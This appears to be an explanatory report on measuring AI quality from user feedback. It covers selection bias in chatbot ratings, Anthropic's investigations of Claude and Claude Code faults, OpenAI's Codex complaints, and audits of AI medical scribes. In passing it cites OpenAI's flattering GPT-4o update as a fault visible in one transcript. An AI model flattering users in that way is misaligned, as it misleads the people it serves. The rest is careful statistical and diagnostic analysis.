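*Do No Harm?* (2026) reports almost no correlation between how often 1,000 medical chatbots hallucinated and how many good or bad reviews they had. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the number of reviews rose almost perfectly in line with the number of users, so it mostly measured popularity. The proportion of bad reviews would have been a better test.

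### What "two thirds positive" could mean

Now set accuracy aside and suppose the hospital only wants to know how many answers satisfy its staff. Call the share of good answers q. Suppose that users who get a good answer rate it with probability r, always with a thumbs-up, and that users who get a bad one are k times as likely to rate it, always with a thumbs-down. Out of N answers there will be N × q × r thumbs-ups and N × (1 − q) × k × r thumbs-downs. Dividing the thumbs-ups by the total gives the share of ratings that are positive:

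p = q / (q + k(1 − q))

N and r cancel out, so collecting more ratings in the same way does nothing to reduce the error.

Suppose 8,300 of 10,000 answers are good (q = 0.83), and 2% of satisfied users and 19% of dissatisfied users rate the answer they get (k = 9.5). The system then collects 166 thumbs-ups and 323 thumbs-downs, so only 34% of the ratings are positive even though 83% of the answers are good.

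These percentages come from *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, in which Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), two engineers at Cisco, say that a deployed system had 34% positive feedback when its true quality was 83%. Their source is an earlier publication that Morandi co-wrote, Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, so there is no independent account of the case. The value 9.5 is what k would have to be for the two percentages to be consistent.

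Now suppose a designer makes the rating button easier to notice, and k falls to 5. If 2% of satisfied users still rate and 10% of dissatisfied users do, there are 166 thumbs-ups and 170 thumbs-downs. The positive share on the dashboard rises 15 points to 49%, even though the quality of the answers hasn't changed.

The value of k can also drift when the feedback button stays the same. In *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, Griot and colleagues found that voluntary feedback on another hospital's assistant fell after the pilot, as its use became routine. If users with complaints are the first to stop rating answers, the ratings will improve even if the answers don't.

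Ratings can still help to compare two versions of a system, as long as k is the same for both. With k at 9.5, an increase in good answers from 83% to 88% raises the share of positive ratings from 34% to 44%. A team running an A/B test with the same button in both groups would see that the new version was better but would overestimate the improvement.

To get from ratings back to quality, rearrange the formula:

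q = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

At the hospital, about two thirds of ratings are positive (p ≈ 2/3). If satisfied and dissatisfied staff are equally likely to rate an answer (k = 1), about 67% of all answers are good. The estimate rises to 86% if dissatisfied staff are three times as likely to rate and to 95% if they are 9.5 times as likely, but falls to 50% if they are half as likely.

Users who don't rate an assistant may be less satisfied than those who do, although people usually assume that complainers dominate the ratings. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) examines 8,880 customer-service sessions at a consumer-goods company, of which customers had rated 537. GPT-4.1 read every transcript and estimated the customer's satisfaction on a five-point scale. Its estimates averaged 3.62 for customers who left a rating and 2.91 for those who did not. The size of this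 gap is uncertain, because Hong and Potteiger work for a company that sells this kind of analysis and they could check the model's estimates only against customers who had rated. The same could happen in a hospital, where a resident who gets a useless answer at three in the morning may just close the window.

Without assumptions about who rates, the hospital can only calculate a lower and an upper bound on the share of satisfactory answers. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) sets out the calculation, which takes the ratings at face value and counts every unrated answer as bad for the lower bound and good for the upper bound. Positive ratings cover about 1.1% of the hospital's interactions (two thirds of 1.6%), and 98.4% have no rating, so the share could be anywhere from about 1% to about 99%.

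Chen and colleagues show that a language model's score for each conversation can narrow such a range, by about 89% in partly simulated tests on customer-service dialogues. This requires assuming that, among users with the same true opinion, the score does not help predict who left a rating.

### Reweighting by topic

Morandi and Viswanathan's method starts from a standard technique in opinion polling. A pollster who has reached too many pensioners counts each pensioner's answer for less. In the same way, their software groups interactions by topic, estimates the quality of the answers on each topic, and weights each estimate by the topic's share of all interactions, including those without a rating:

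Q = Σ π_c × q_c

Here π_c is the share of all interactions that belong to topic c, and q_c is the share of good answers on that topic.

In a hypothetical example, 80% of the questions to the hospital's assistant are requests for summaries and 20% are about discharge planning, but each type receives half of the ratings. If 90% of the summary ratings and 40% of the discharge planning ratings are positive, the plain average is 65% (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40). Weighting each type by its share of questions gives 80% (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40).

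Reweighting by topic corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but not for dissatisfied users being more likely to rate. The estimate is right only if, within each topic, people are equally likely to rate good and bad answers (k = 1 in the notation above). If k were 9.5 in both topics and 83% of answers were good in each, only 34% of the ratings in each topic would be positive, and any weighted average of the two would also be 34%.

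Morandi and Viswanathan therefore built a version that allows for dissatisfied users rating more often. For each topic, it has to estimate the share of good answers and the separate rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users rate. But the data for each topic provide only two numbers, the total ratings and how many were positive, which aren't enough to determine three unknowns. A good system whose dissatisfied users rate more often can produce the same counts as a bad system whose users all rate equally often. To distinguish between such cases, the researchers added outside estimates that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate, with a wide margin around both figures.

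They tested this on a public collection of chatbot answers scored by GPT-4, counting a score of 7 or more out of 10 as good. They then simulated users who rated some of the answers, with a different k for each topic, and measured how far each method's estimate was from the true figure of 62.5%.

| Highest possible k | Error of plain average (points) | Error of reweighting by topic (points) | Error with outside knowledge added (points) |
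|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

With outside knowledge, the estimate is off by 4 to 13 points, while the plain average is off by as much as 43. (The paper's abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results include errors as low as 2.5.) Where k could reach 10, the four versions without outside knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points, even though three of them tried to allow for dissatisfied users rating more often, either topic by topic or overall. But when satisfied and dissatisfied users rated equally often, outside knowledge made the estimate much worse because it corrected for a bias that didn't exist.

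The test conditions also favored the model. In the simulation, satisfied users gave ratings 7% of the time on average, exactly the rate the researchers had assumed when they set up the model. They also dropped the 49% of interactions that fitted no topic, but real traffic may contain just as many. With k up to 10, the model's 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%, which is too wide to show whether a typical update had helped.

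Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company get this outside knowledge from its feedback dashboard by assuming that about half of all answers are good. k is then the number of thumbs-downs divided by the number of thumbs-ups. In the 34% case k is 1.94 (66 ÷ 34), and the rearranged formula gives a quality of 50%, as it would for any dashboard, because 50% was the assumption. Their full model treats the value of k as approximate, so its estimate can move away from 50%, but it still starts from a guess about the quality it is supposed to measure. They argue that the guess is harmless if true quality lies between 30% and 70%, a range they consider wider than is reasonable for any commercial product, but the true quality in their own real case was 83%, which is outside that range.

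### Asking or auditing a random sample

To learn what users who don't normally leave ratings think, the hospital could instead choose some interactions at random and ask those users. If it chose 400, everyone replied and 83% were satisfied, the margin of error would be about 3.7 points either way. Those replies would be far more informative than the 1,196 ratings it already has. The total number of sessions hardly affects the margin, so 400 replies would work just as well for the more than 150,000 sessions the system had handled by July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page.

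Not everyone will reply. Suppose 300 of the 400 do, and 249 of them are satisfied. If all 100 who ignored the request were dissatisfied, the satisfied share of the sample would be 62%, and if all 100 were satisfied, it would be 87%. This range is still wide, but much narrower than 1% to 99%. The hospital should therefore put its effort into getting replies from the people it has picked, with a reminder or a single-tap question, rather than into asking more people.

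Shah and colleagues say that the ChatEHR team already samples users for feedback, and Unell and colleagues suggest targeting requests at the groups that seldom rate. The hospital could ask residents twice as often as other staff, then give each resident's reply half the weight. It could also use a random survey to estimate k, the number of times more likely dissatisfied users are to rate an answer than satisfied users. If 83% of those surveyed were satisfied but only 34% of button ratings were positive, k would be about 9.5, and the hospital could use that figure to correct its everyday ratings until the next survey.

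Users still can't report an omission they haven't noticed. To find these omissions, the hospital needs clinicians to check a random sample of answers against the records, which is expensive. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians took a median of 18 minutes per case to review an AI note-taker's work and write marking criteria for it. At that pace, auditing 400 answers would take 120 hours, or 240 with two reviewers for each answer. The second reviewer is probably worth having because reviewers can disagree. In a trial of AI-written discharge summaries described by Stanford University (2026), a physician judged one summary likely to cause moderate harm, and independent reviewers then decided it posed no risk.

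An LLM judge can reduce the number of answers the clinicians need to check. Suppose the judge passes 90% of all the assistant's answers. The clinicians check a random 400 and pass 83% of them, while the judge passes 90% of the same 400. The judge is too lenient by 7 percentage points, so the best estimate for all the answers is 90% minus 7 points, or 83%. Chen and colleagues point out that such methods require the human labels to come from a random subset. If the clinicians checked only answers that users had rated, the corrected estimate would have the same selection bias as the users' ratings.

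A random audit is good for estimating how common a problem is, but poor at finding rare, serious errors. If 400 audited answers contained no dangerous error, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75% (by rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size). Over 74,729 interactions, that would be about 560 dangerous answers. The thumbs-down button is more useful for finding such errors, because a single complaint can lead the hospital to a serious fault. One cardiologist who had asked for a timeline of a patient's history wrote, "This is the worst example I've seen of false information being presented". The hospital should investigate that answer whatever the value of k.

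## Complaints about Claude as a sign of technical faults

When customers complain that a software company's AI model has got worse since last week, the complaint is harder to check than one about a hospital summary, which staff can compare with the patient's record. The company's engineers may have broken something, the customers may have happened to get several bad responses, or their expectations may have risen.

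Anthropic has published two investigations of such complaints about its Claude models. The first covers August and September 2025, and the second covers complaints about Claude Code, the company's assistant for programmers, in March and April 2026. Each time, the company found three real faults.

| Fault | Active | Who met it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 0.8% of requests to one model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
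| Stray characters and errors in answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Some users of three models |
| Likeliest next word sometimes lost | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Users of one model, possibly some users of two others |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code users who kept the default |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Claude Code sessions left idle for over an hour |
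| Limit on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Code users on three models |

### Three bugs in the summer of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the first complaints to early August. The company's systems had begun sending a few requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a coming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. At the peak, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, a share that can exceed 16% because one person sends many requests. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same server, so some users got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

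The second bug was a faulty setting on one type of chip. It occasionally made Claude produce very improbable words, so a user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The third bug was the hardest to diagnose. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and choosing at random from the most likely ones. Since December 2024, a workaround had been hiding a fault in the software that finds those words. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The software then sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as which operations the chip had just run and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

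Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and made its first fix on 2 September, about four weeks after the first complaints. Its status page post *Model output quality* (2025) announced on 12 September, more than five weeks after those complaints, that it had identified the root causes. Anthropic can act far more quickly when a fault produces error messages, because software can count failed requests automatically but doesn't register a mediocre answer as a failure. When requests to Claude Fable 5.2 began failing on 27 November 2026, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) announced the problem at 10:34 and a fix at 10:40.

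### Three product changes in the spring of 2026

The second episode began when Anthropic responded to user feedback. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons, and in February 2026 the default for the new Opus 4.6 model was high. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. On 4 March Anthropic made medium the default and notified users in a pop-up message.

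Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium. In April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team still defended medium as a "sweet spot" for most users in a post on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, though he planned to test high effort for business customers. On 7 April, after more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change for everyone.

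Both groups of users were probably right about their own experience. People who are happy with a setting have little reason to write in, so high effort brings complaints about waiting and medium effort brings complaints about quality. A company that relies only on complaints could keep switching between the two settings indefinitely. Complaints about quality also arrive later, because users see a frozen screen at once but bad code may not cause trouble for days. One user replied to Cherny that he hadn't known about the new default until the quality of the output collapsed, and that repairing the damage had taken him perhaps a day.

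The large number of users who stayed on medium is weak evidence that they liked it, for the same reason that GPT-4o's high usage was weak evidence when it was the default. Anthropic could have learned more from an A/B test of how long users' tasks took at each setting, including time spent waiting and fixing mistakes. Still, the complaints were a good enough reason to change a default back.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save time and money. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to why it made each edit. Engineers meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away, but the program mistakenly kept deleting it at every later step of the session. Claude had less and less record of its reasons as it worked, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the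 system from reusing stored computation. Anthropic believes this is why other users made what would have looked like an unrelated complaint, that their usage allowance was running out too fast.

Anthropic made the third change when it released Opus 4.7, a wordy model. It added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Combined with other prompt changes, the line made the model worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it after four days.

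### How an obvious fault disappears in the total

In both episodes Anthropic found the early complaints hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. An example with invented numbers shows why. If an assistant has 100,000 sessions a day and users complain about 0.5% of them, it gets 500 complaints. If a fault then affects 1% of sessions and users complain about 5% of those, the 1,000 affected sessions bring 50 complaints instead of the usual 5, and the day's total rises from 500 to 545.

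The total also varies by chance. For a count of rare events, the typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is roughly the square root of the expected count. Here that is about 22, so a rise of 45 is about two standard errors, and chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about once every six weeks. Real complaint counts vary more than this because they change with weekends and news and because one angry post prompts others, so few people would notice a 9% rise.

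Within the affected sessions nobody could miss it. The company expects 5 complaints there, with a standard error of about 2, and gets 50.

The engineers will see this only if they divide the sessions by something related to the fault. If they split them into equal halves by operating system, and the fault is unrelated to operating systems, complaints in each half rise from 250 to about 272. That is only 1.4 standard errors, less noticeable than the rise in the total. To catch the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, Anthropic would have had to separate the sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and nobody had a reason to do that before suspecting the bug.

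Checking many slices also produces false alarms. The same problem arises in statistical tests for harm to particular groups of people. Suppose the company divides its traffic into 100 slices of 1,000 sessions and investigates every slice with 10 or more complaints. About three slices a day will reach that threshold by chance. Raising the threshold to 15 would reduce false alarms to about one every six weeks and still easily catch a slice with 50 complaints.

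Reading the complaints might not help either. Only 50 of the 545 come from affected sessions, so an engineer who read ten at random would find about one of these. The other nine would be about bad luck, hard tasks or disappointment, and the engineer might reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong.

In 2025, Anthropic's problem was harder to diagnose because several faults with different symptoms overlapped. The result looked to the company like "random, inconsistent degradation". Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but the engineers didn't connect the two because the change had seemed routine. The fault in OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was easier to identify because it was visible in a single transcript.

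OpenAI faced the harder kind of problem in autumn 2025, when users complained about Codex, its rival to Claude Code. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) describes how the team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace each report to the exact hardware that produced the answer. The team also built a statistical model of whether users kept coming back, based on details such as software version, time of day and type of chip. The model gave some support to tests in which older hardware had done slightly worse, and OpenAI stopped using that hardware.

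### Why the tests found nothing wrong

Anthropic's offline evaluations missed the 2025 bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If Claude writes a bad line of code and then corrects it, a test that checks only the final program will record a success, but a user watching it work would see the mistake.

The tests were also noisy. In January 2026 programmers on Hacker News discussed an outside benchmark that ran Claude Code on 50 tasks once a day. A co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, objected that much of the movement in the scores could be chance, and recommended using 300 tasks and running them five or ten times a day. If the model solves about half the tasks, the margin of error on one run is about 14 percentage points either way with 50 tasks, and still about 6 with 300. Thariq of the Claude Code team confirmed in the same discussion that the company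 had introduced a fault on 26 January and removed it on the 28th, so the suspicion of a fault was correct, even though the noisy daily scores were poor evidence for it.

The length limit of April 2026 shows how small a harmful change can be. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline. During the later investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. If that means 3 percentage points, and the model solves about half the tasks, a team would need roughly 2,200 tasks for each version for the drop to reach two standard errors. Fewer would be enough if both versions attempted the same tasks.

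The bug that deleted reasoning got past code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so short tests missed it. Many employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Even when staff tested external builds, an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

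The evaluations had, however, detected the loss of quality from the lower effort setting. Anthropic knew that medium effort was slightly less intelligent but misjudged how much users would mind. Better tests would not have prevented that mistake, but feedback could correct it.

### What engineers were allowed to read

When tests don't detect a fault, engineers want to see the conversations that went wrong. In 2025 Anthropic's privacy rules limited when its engineers could do this, particularly if the user had not submitted the conversation as feedback. The rules protect customers, whose sessions may contain confidential code, but they kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

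According to its *Data usage* page as it stood in August 2025, Anthropic stored Claude Code transcripts that users sent as feedback for only 30 days. A transcript sent on 5 August, when the first bug appeared, would have been due for deletion on 4 September, the day of the fix. Anthropic now keeps transcripts sent through Claude Code's feedback command for five years.

Anthropic's other channels collect less. A short survey in Claude Code asks users how the session is going and records only their rating. Anthropic may then ask permission to upload the transcript, which it keeps for up to six months, but it never asks customers whose contracts rule out data retention.

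A company can reasonably collect more than bare ratings without keeping whole conversations. To group complaints, it needs the software version, the server, the effort setting and perhaps the idle time, none of which reveals much about a customer's code. It needs the conversation text for only a few examples, and it can ask the users concerned for those.

A few examples can rule out an explanation. In April 2026 one user posted the reference numbers of five sessions he had submitted as feedback, and Cherny read all five. Every request in the logs was set to high effort, so the new default could not be the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the steps where it invented facts, and had been correct in the steps where it reasoned at length. Cherny suggested switching off a feature that lets the model decide how much to think. The user did so and reported equally poor results. Anthropic did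 not list that feature among the three causes it later published.

A much larger set of evidence was harder to use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes how a user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that Claude had started editing code before researching it properly and that its reasoning had become shorter. Cherny objected that a recent change had hidden the reasoning from users, so stored sessions could show less reasoning than the model had done. Laurenzo also dated much of the decline to late February, before any of the three changes. InfoQ judges that the symptoms she reported closely match the causes Anthropic found, but she could not identify those causes from her data.

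A reproducible example avoids most of these problems. An engineer can run the same request on the old version and the new one, then undo one change at a time and see when the fault disappears. As with the transcripts of GPT-4o's flattery, it doesn't matter whether the sender is a typical user. Anthropic says that users who sent in their sessions or posted specific, reproducible examples ultimately made it possible to find and fix the 2026 faults.

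In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch recounts how a security change that OpenAI released on 1 October 2025 altered the settings Codex passed to other programs. On some computers, those programs silently switched to another way of working. Fitch notes that such faults lead to vague reports that a tool "feels slow". OpenAI investigated for a week in October but did not find the problem. On 8 January 2026, Fitch told the company the cause and sent a way to reproduce the problem and measurements of its effect. A fix followed the next day.

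### Do users imagine the decline?

Sceptics can point out that people complain about declining AI models all the time, often for reasons unrelated to faults. There is now good evidence for part of this view. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and kept only votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17%.

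Individual voters also became harsher, so newcomers can't account for the whole rise. In 2024 voters still picked the stronger model as often as before, which suggests that they could tell good answers from bad but had raised their standard for an acceptable one. The questions may also have become harder in ways the researchers could not see, since they had no access to the text, although controlling for topic and difficulty barely changed the result.

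OpenAI's investigation of complaints about Codex also found technical faults. There were several small ones rather than a single large one, including a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Changes in how people use a product can also worsen their results, even if the product stays the same. The investigation found that more sessions had become so long that Codex had to summarise the conversation and start afresh, which makes it less accurate.

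However, models change more often than companies announce. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an inexpensive way to detect these changes from outside the company. The researchers sent models the same query every hour, recorded the probabilities the models gave to possible next words, and looked for sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. Nearly all involved models that anyone can download and host, so they are weak evidence about Anthropic, and a change does not necessarily make a model worse.

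*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) classified Reddit posts about AI models up to the end of 2025 and found that the negative share of posts about Anthropic's models fell from 49% to 27% in two years. Opinion worsened after only one Claude release, Claude 4.1 in August 2025, when the negative share rose by 6.4 points. The three bugs of that summer are an obvious explanation, but disappointment with the new model could also have caused the rise.

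Users were right that something was wrong in both of Anthropic's episodes, and Willison (2026) agreed about the second. Users were less reliable about the cause. Many suspected Anthropic of secretly serving a weaker model to save money, which the company denies. The first complaints of August 2025 may have been largely coincidental, since the only known bug at that time affected under 1% of requests to one model.

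Users' standards rise slowly and for all models at once, while a fault usually begins on a particular day in one part of the traffic. Comparing parts of the traffic on the same day therefore removes most of the effect of rising standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu made a similar correction for 18 models. They subtracted the monthly change in votes on all the other models from each model's own change, and the average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could also keep an old, unchanged version of its product in use as a comparison.

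### What Anthropic changed

After the first episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating feedback without giving up privacy. These measures did not prevent the second episode six months later. The new faults were in Claude Code, the software around the model, so tests of the model alone could have missed them.

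After the second episode Anthropic announced measures aimed more directly at what had gone wrong:

- It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and test the effect of each line.
- It will release any change that might reduce intelligence gradually, after a longer trial period.
- More of its staff will use exactly the same build as the public.
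- It will give its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. With that access, Opus 4.7 found the bug that deleted reasoning, while Opus 4.6 did not.

Gradual release should help most with changes like the length limit, which can affect every session. If 1% of users get the new version first, the company can count their complaints separately, and in the earlier illustration their 50 complaints would stand out against the expected 5. Gradual release helps much less with a fault that occurs only in an unusual situation. If only 1% of sessions stay idle for an hour, a release to 1% of users produces ten affected sessions a day. At a 5% complaint rate, the company would get one complaint every two days.

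Complaints also depend on someone noticing the fault. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that programmers working alongside Claude Code notice bad work and can correct it, but that in an automated process the damage may not show until several tasks later.

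## AI note-taking in clinics, as doctors report it and as audits find it

An AI scribe is a program that uses audio of a medical consultation to draft the note for the patient's record. It transcribes the audio, identifies who said what, and writes up what belongs in the note, such as the history of the illness and the treatment plan. The doctor is supposed to read, correct and sign the draft.

Doctors have good reasons to want AI note-taking. American clinicians work 57 hours a week on average, seven of them on administration, according to the 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report spending about 30% less time on documentation per visit with an AI scribe. They also found that the scribe had turned the drug name pantoprazole into the Dutch word for "plant care". Doctors are likely to notice an error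 that obvious before they sign the note, but a wrong dose that looks plausible is much easier to miss.

### What doctors in one hospital system wrote

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied the comments that doctors in a University of California hospital system had typed into the app of their AI scribe, made by Abridge. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 consultations and left 467 comments, fewer than one per hundred consultations. 415 of the doctors left none, and one wrote 151, almost a third of the total.

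To sort the comments, the researchers used software that converted each one into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for comments with similar meanings. A second program grouped comments whose numbers were close together and set aside any that fit no group. The researchers then read the groups and named them.

The first attempt went badly. The software set aside 148 comments as fitting no group, although they clearly included reports of errors. Some of the groups it did form had little to do with safety, such as praise, sentence fragments and the single word "comprehensive". The researchers removed those groups and ran the software again on the remaining 390 comments, which gave clearer results. (The counts in their table for the first attempt add up to 482 comments rather than 467, so it is unclear exactly how many they removed.)

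The largest group in the second attempt, 72 of the 390 comments (18.5%), was about medication. Doctors reported misspelt drug names, wrong doses and instructions too vague to tell a patient how to taper off a drug. Another 15.1% of comments were about discussions the scribe had left out, including the risks and benefits of surgery, and 9.5% were about mix-ups over who had said what.

The 18.5% depends on what counts as a safety comment. The 390 include 34 about formatting and 61 about wording, names and pronouns. Without those, the medication share would be 24%. Neither figure measures how often the scribe gets a drug wrong, because both are shares of comments rather than of notes. The comments are good evidence that medication errors happen in real consultations. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, provides some support, reporting that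 the patients' body Healthwatch England found the same kind of error in England, where 27 scribes are in use.

### How one sleep specialist became a finding

The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine. The scribe had left out sleep schedules, symptoms and the phone number of the sleep centre. Dai and colleagues think this group reflects one sleep specialist who wrote many comments. The same doctor presumably also wrote most of the 22 comments praising the scribe for getting the "s" right in "restless legs syndrome", which were removed after the first attempt.

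Ranking problems by number of comments would therefore have put sleep medicine second, ahead of missing surgical discussions. The scribe may be bad at sleep medicine, but the comments can't show that it is worse there than in, say, dermatology, where perhaps nobody chose to comment.

The researchers kept at most ten comments from each doctor to limit the influence of prolific writers. This cap affected only five doctors but cut the total from 390 comments to 101. Those five accounted for 50 of the remaining comments, so everyone else had written only 51, which implies that the five had written about 340 of the original 390.

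The sleep group remained after the cap, with 13 comments, probably because the researchers kept the ten comments closest to each doctor's average comment, and a sleep specialist's average comment is about sleep. The medication group also remained, with 21 of the 101 comments. This makes the medication finding more credible, because it no longer depends on five people. Counting how many different doctors raised each problem would be better still, because 67 comments from one person would then count once.

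Doctors' reports were more mixed in a separate survey, which drew 428 responses from 279 doctors, most of whom used other companies' scribes. Some described invented diagnoses and wrongly recorded immunisations, while others said the scribe made fewer mistakes than they did when typing and listening at once.

### An audit of three scribes

An auditor can look for errors that nobody has reported. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three unnamed commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and checked the resulting 565 notes. The consultations were British recordings with actors, simulated American visits, and scenarios the researchers wrote. No real patients took part.

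A language model searched every note twelve times, usually for one kind of error at a time, and flagged 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two other language-model reviewers then compared each of these with the transcript, instructed to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, some of them duplicates, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one.

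Many of these errors look plausible in the note. One patient was to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. Another patient, who had chest pain, gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. That error could lead a doctor to withhold a drug that heart attack patients need. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have happened because the consultations were by telephone.

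The researchers then measured how much their result depended on the strictness of the review. They had the stricter of their two reviewers judge 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, again under a lenient instruction. This time it was to accept even a minor error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record.

| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors accepted | Notes with at least one error |
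|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to review leniently | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes could thus support a headline of "one in four" or "nearly all". Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked samples and upheld 32 of 33 accepted errors, which suggests that the strict count contains few false alarms. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine. Either clinicians' standard is closer to the lenient one, or they tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged.

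Other features of the audit could make the scribes look worse than they are in a clinic. The scribes had no patient records to draw on, and the rate falls from 31.3% to 24.8% when the count excludes invented names, sexes and dates, which a record might have prevented. The audit also had no doctors' notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's study in which reviewers found invented statements in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, but they used none of their own products in the audit and released their prompts and findings.

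### What a doctor's silence can mean

Doctors in California commented on fewer than 1% of consultations, while even the strict audit found errors in about 30% of notes. When a doctor sends no comment, the note may have no errors, or the doctor may have missed an error or corrected it without reporting it.

Doctors notice more problems than they report unprompted. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors who had volunteered to try an AI scribe agreed to check some of the notes it drafted for them. They checked 356 drafts and had some concern about 32%. They found omissions in 18% and invented statements in 11.5%, and judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could do serious harm if nobody corrected it. Filling in the form took a median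 of 38 seconds, so asking doctors about a few notes each takes little of their time.

The 32% is close to the audit's 31.3%, but the similarity doesn't confirm either figure, since the audit's figure would have been very different under another standard.

Many doctors seem to correct errors without reporting them. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who used these tools, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, and 41% said they corrected nearly all of it. About half thought the errors insignificant or minor, which would be a good reason not to report them.

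Some evidence also suggests that doctors miss errors. Fox and colleagues cite another company's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the difference may be due to false alarms by the software.

Edits, a form of implicit feedback, could fill part of the gap, but they are hard to interpret. Of the 960 notes with editing data at Davis, doctors left 14.9% unchanged, and those notes may have been perfect or unread. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, and personal style probably explains much of that difference.

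Combining the California comments with the audit gives only a rough estimate of how often doctors report errors. There were 390 safety comments on 50,123 consultations, or 0.78%. If 31.3% of notes had errors, doctors would have reported about 2.5% of the faulty notes (0.78 ÷ 31.3). At the lenient rate of 96.5%, they would have reported about 0.8%.

The two numbers can't be compared directly. The audited scribes are anonymous, so Abridge's may not be among them, and the consultations were simulated. The California comments include complaints about formatting, which the audit might not have counted as errors. The audit's count also includes errors that no doctor had a chance to see.

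To calculate a real reporting rate, the hospital would have to audit a random sample of its own notes against the recordings and check which of the faulty notes had received a comment. The sample would have to be large, because with comments on 0.93% of consultations, 400 audited notes would include about four with a comment.

### Turning comments into a checklist

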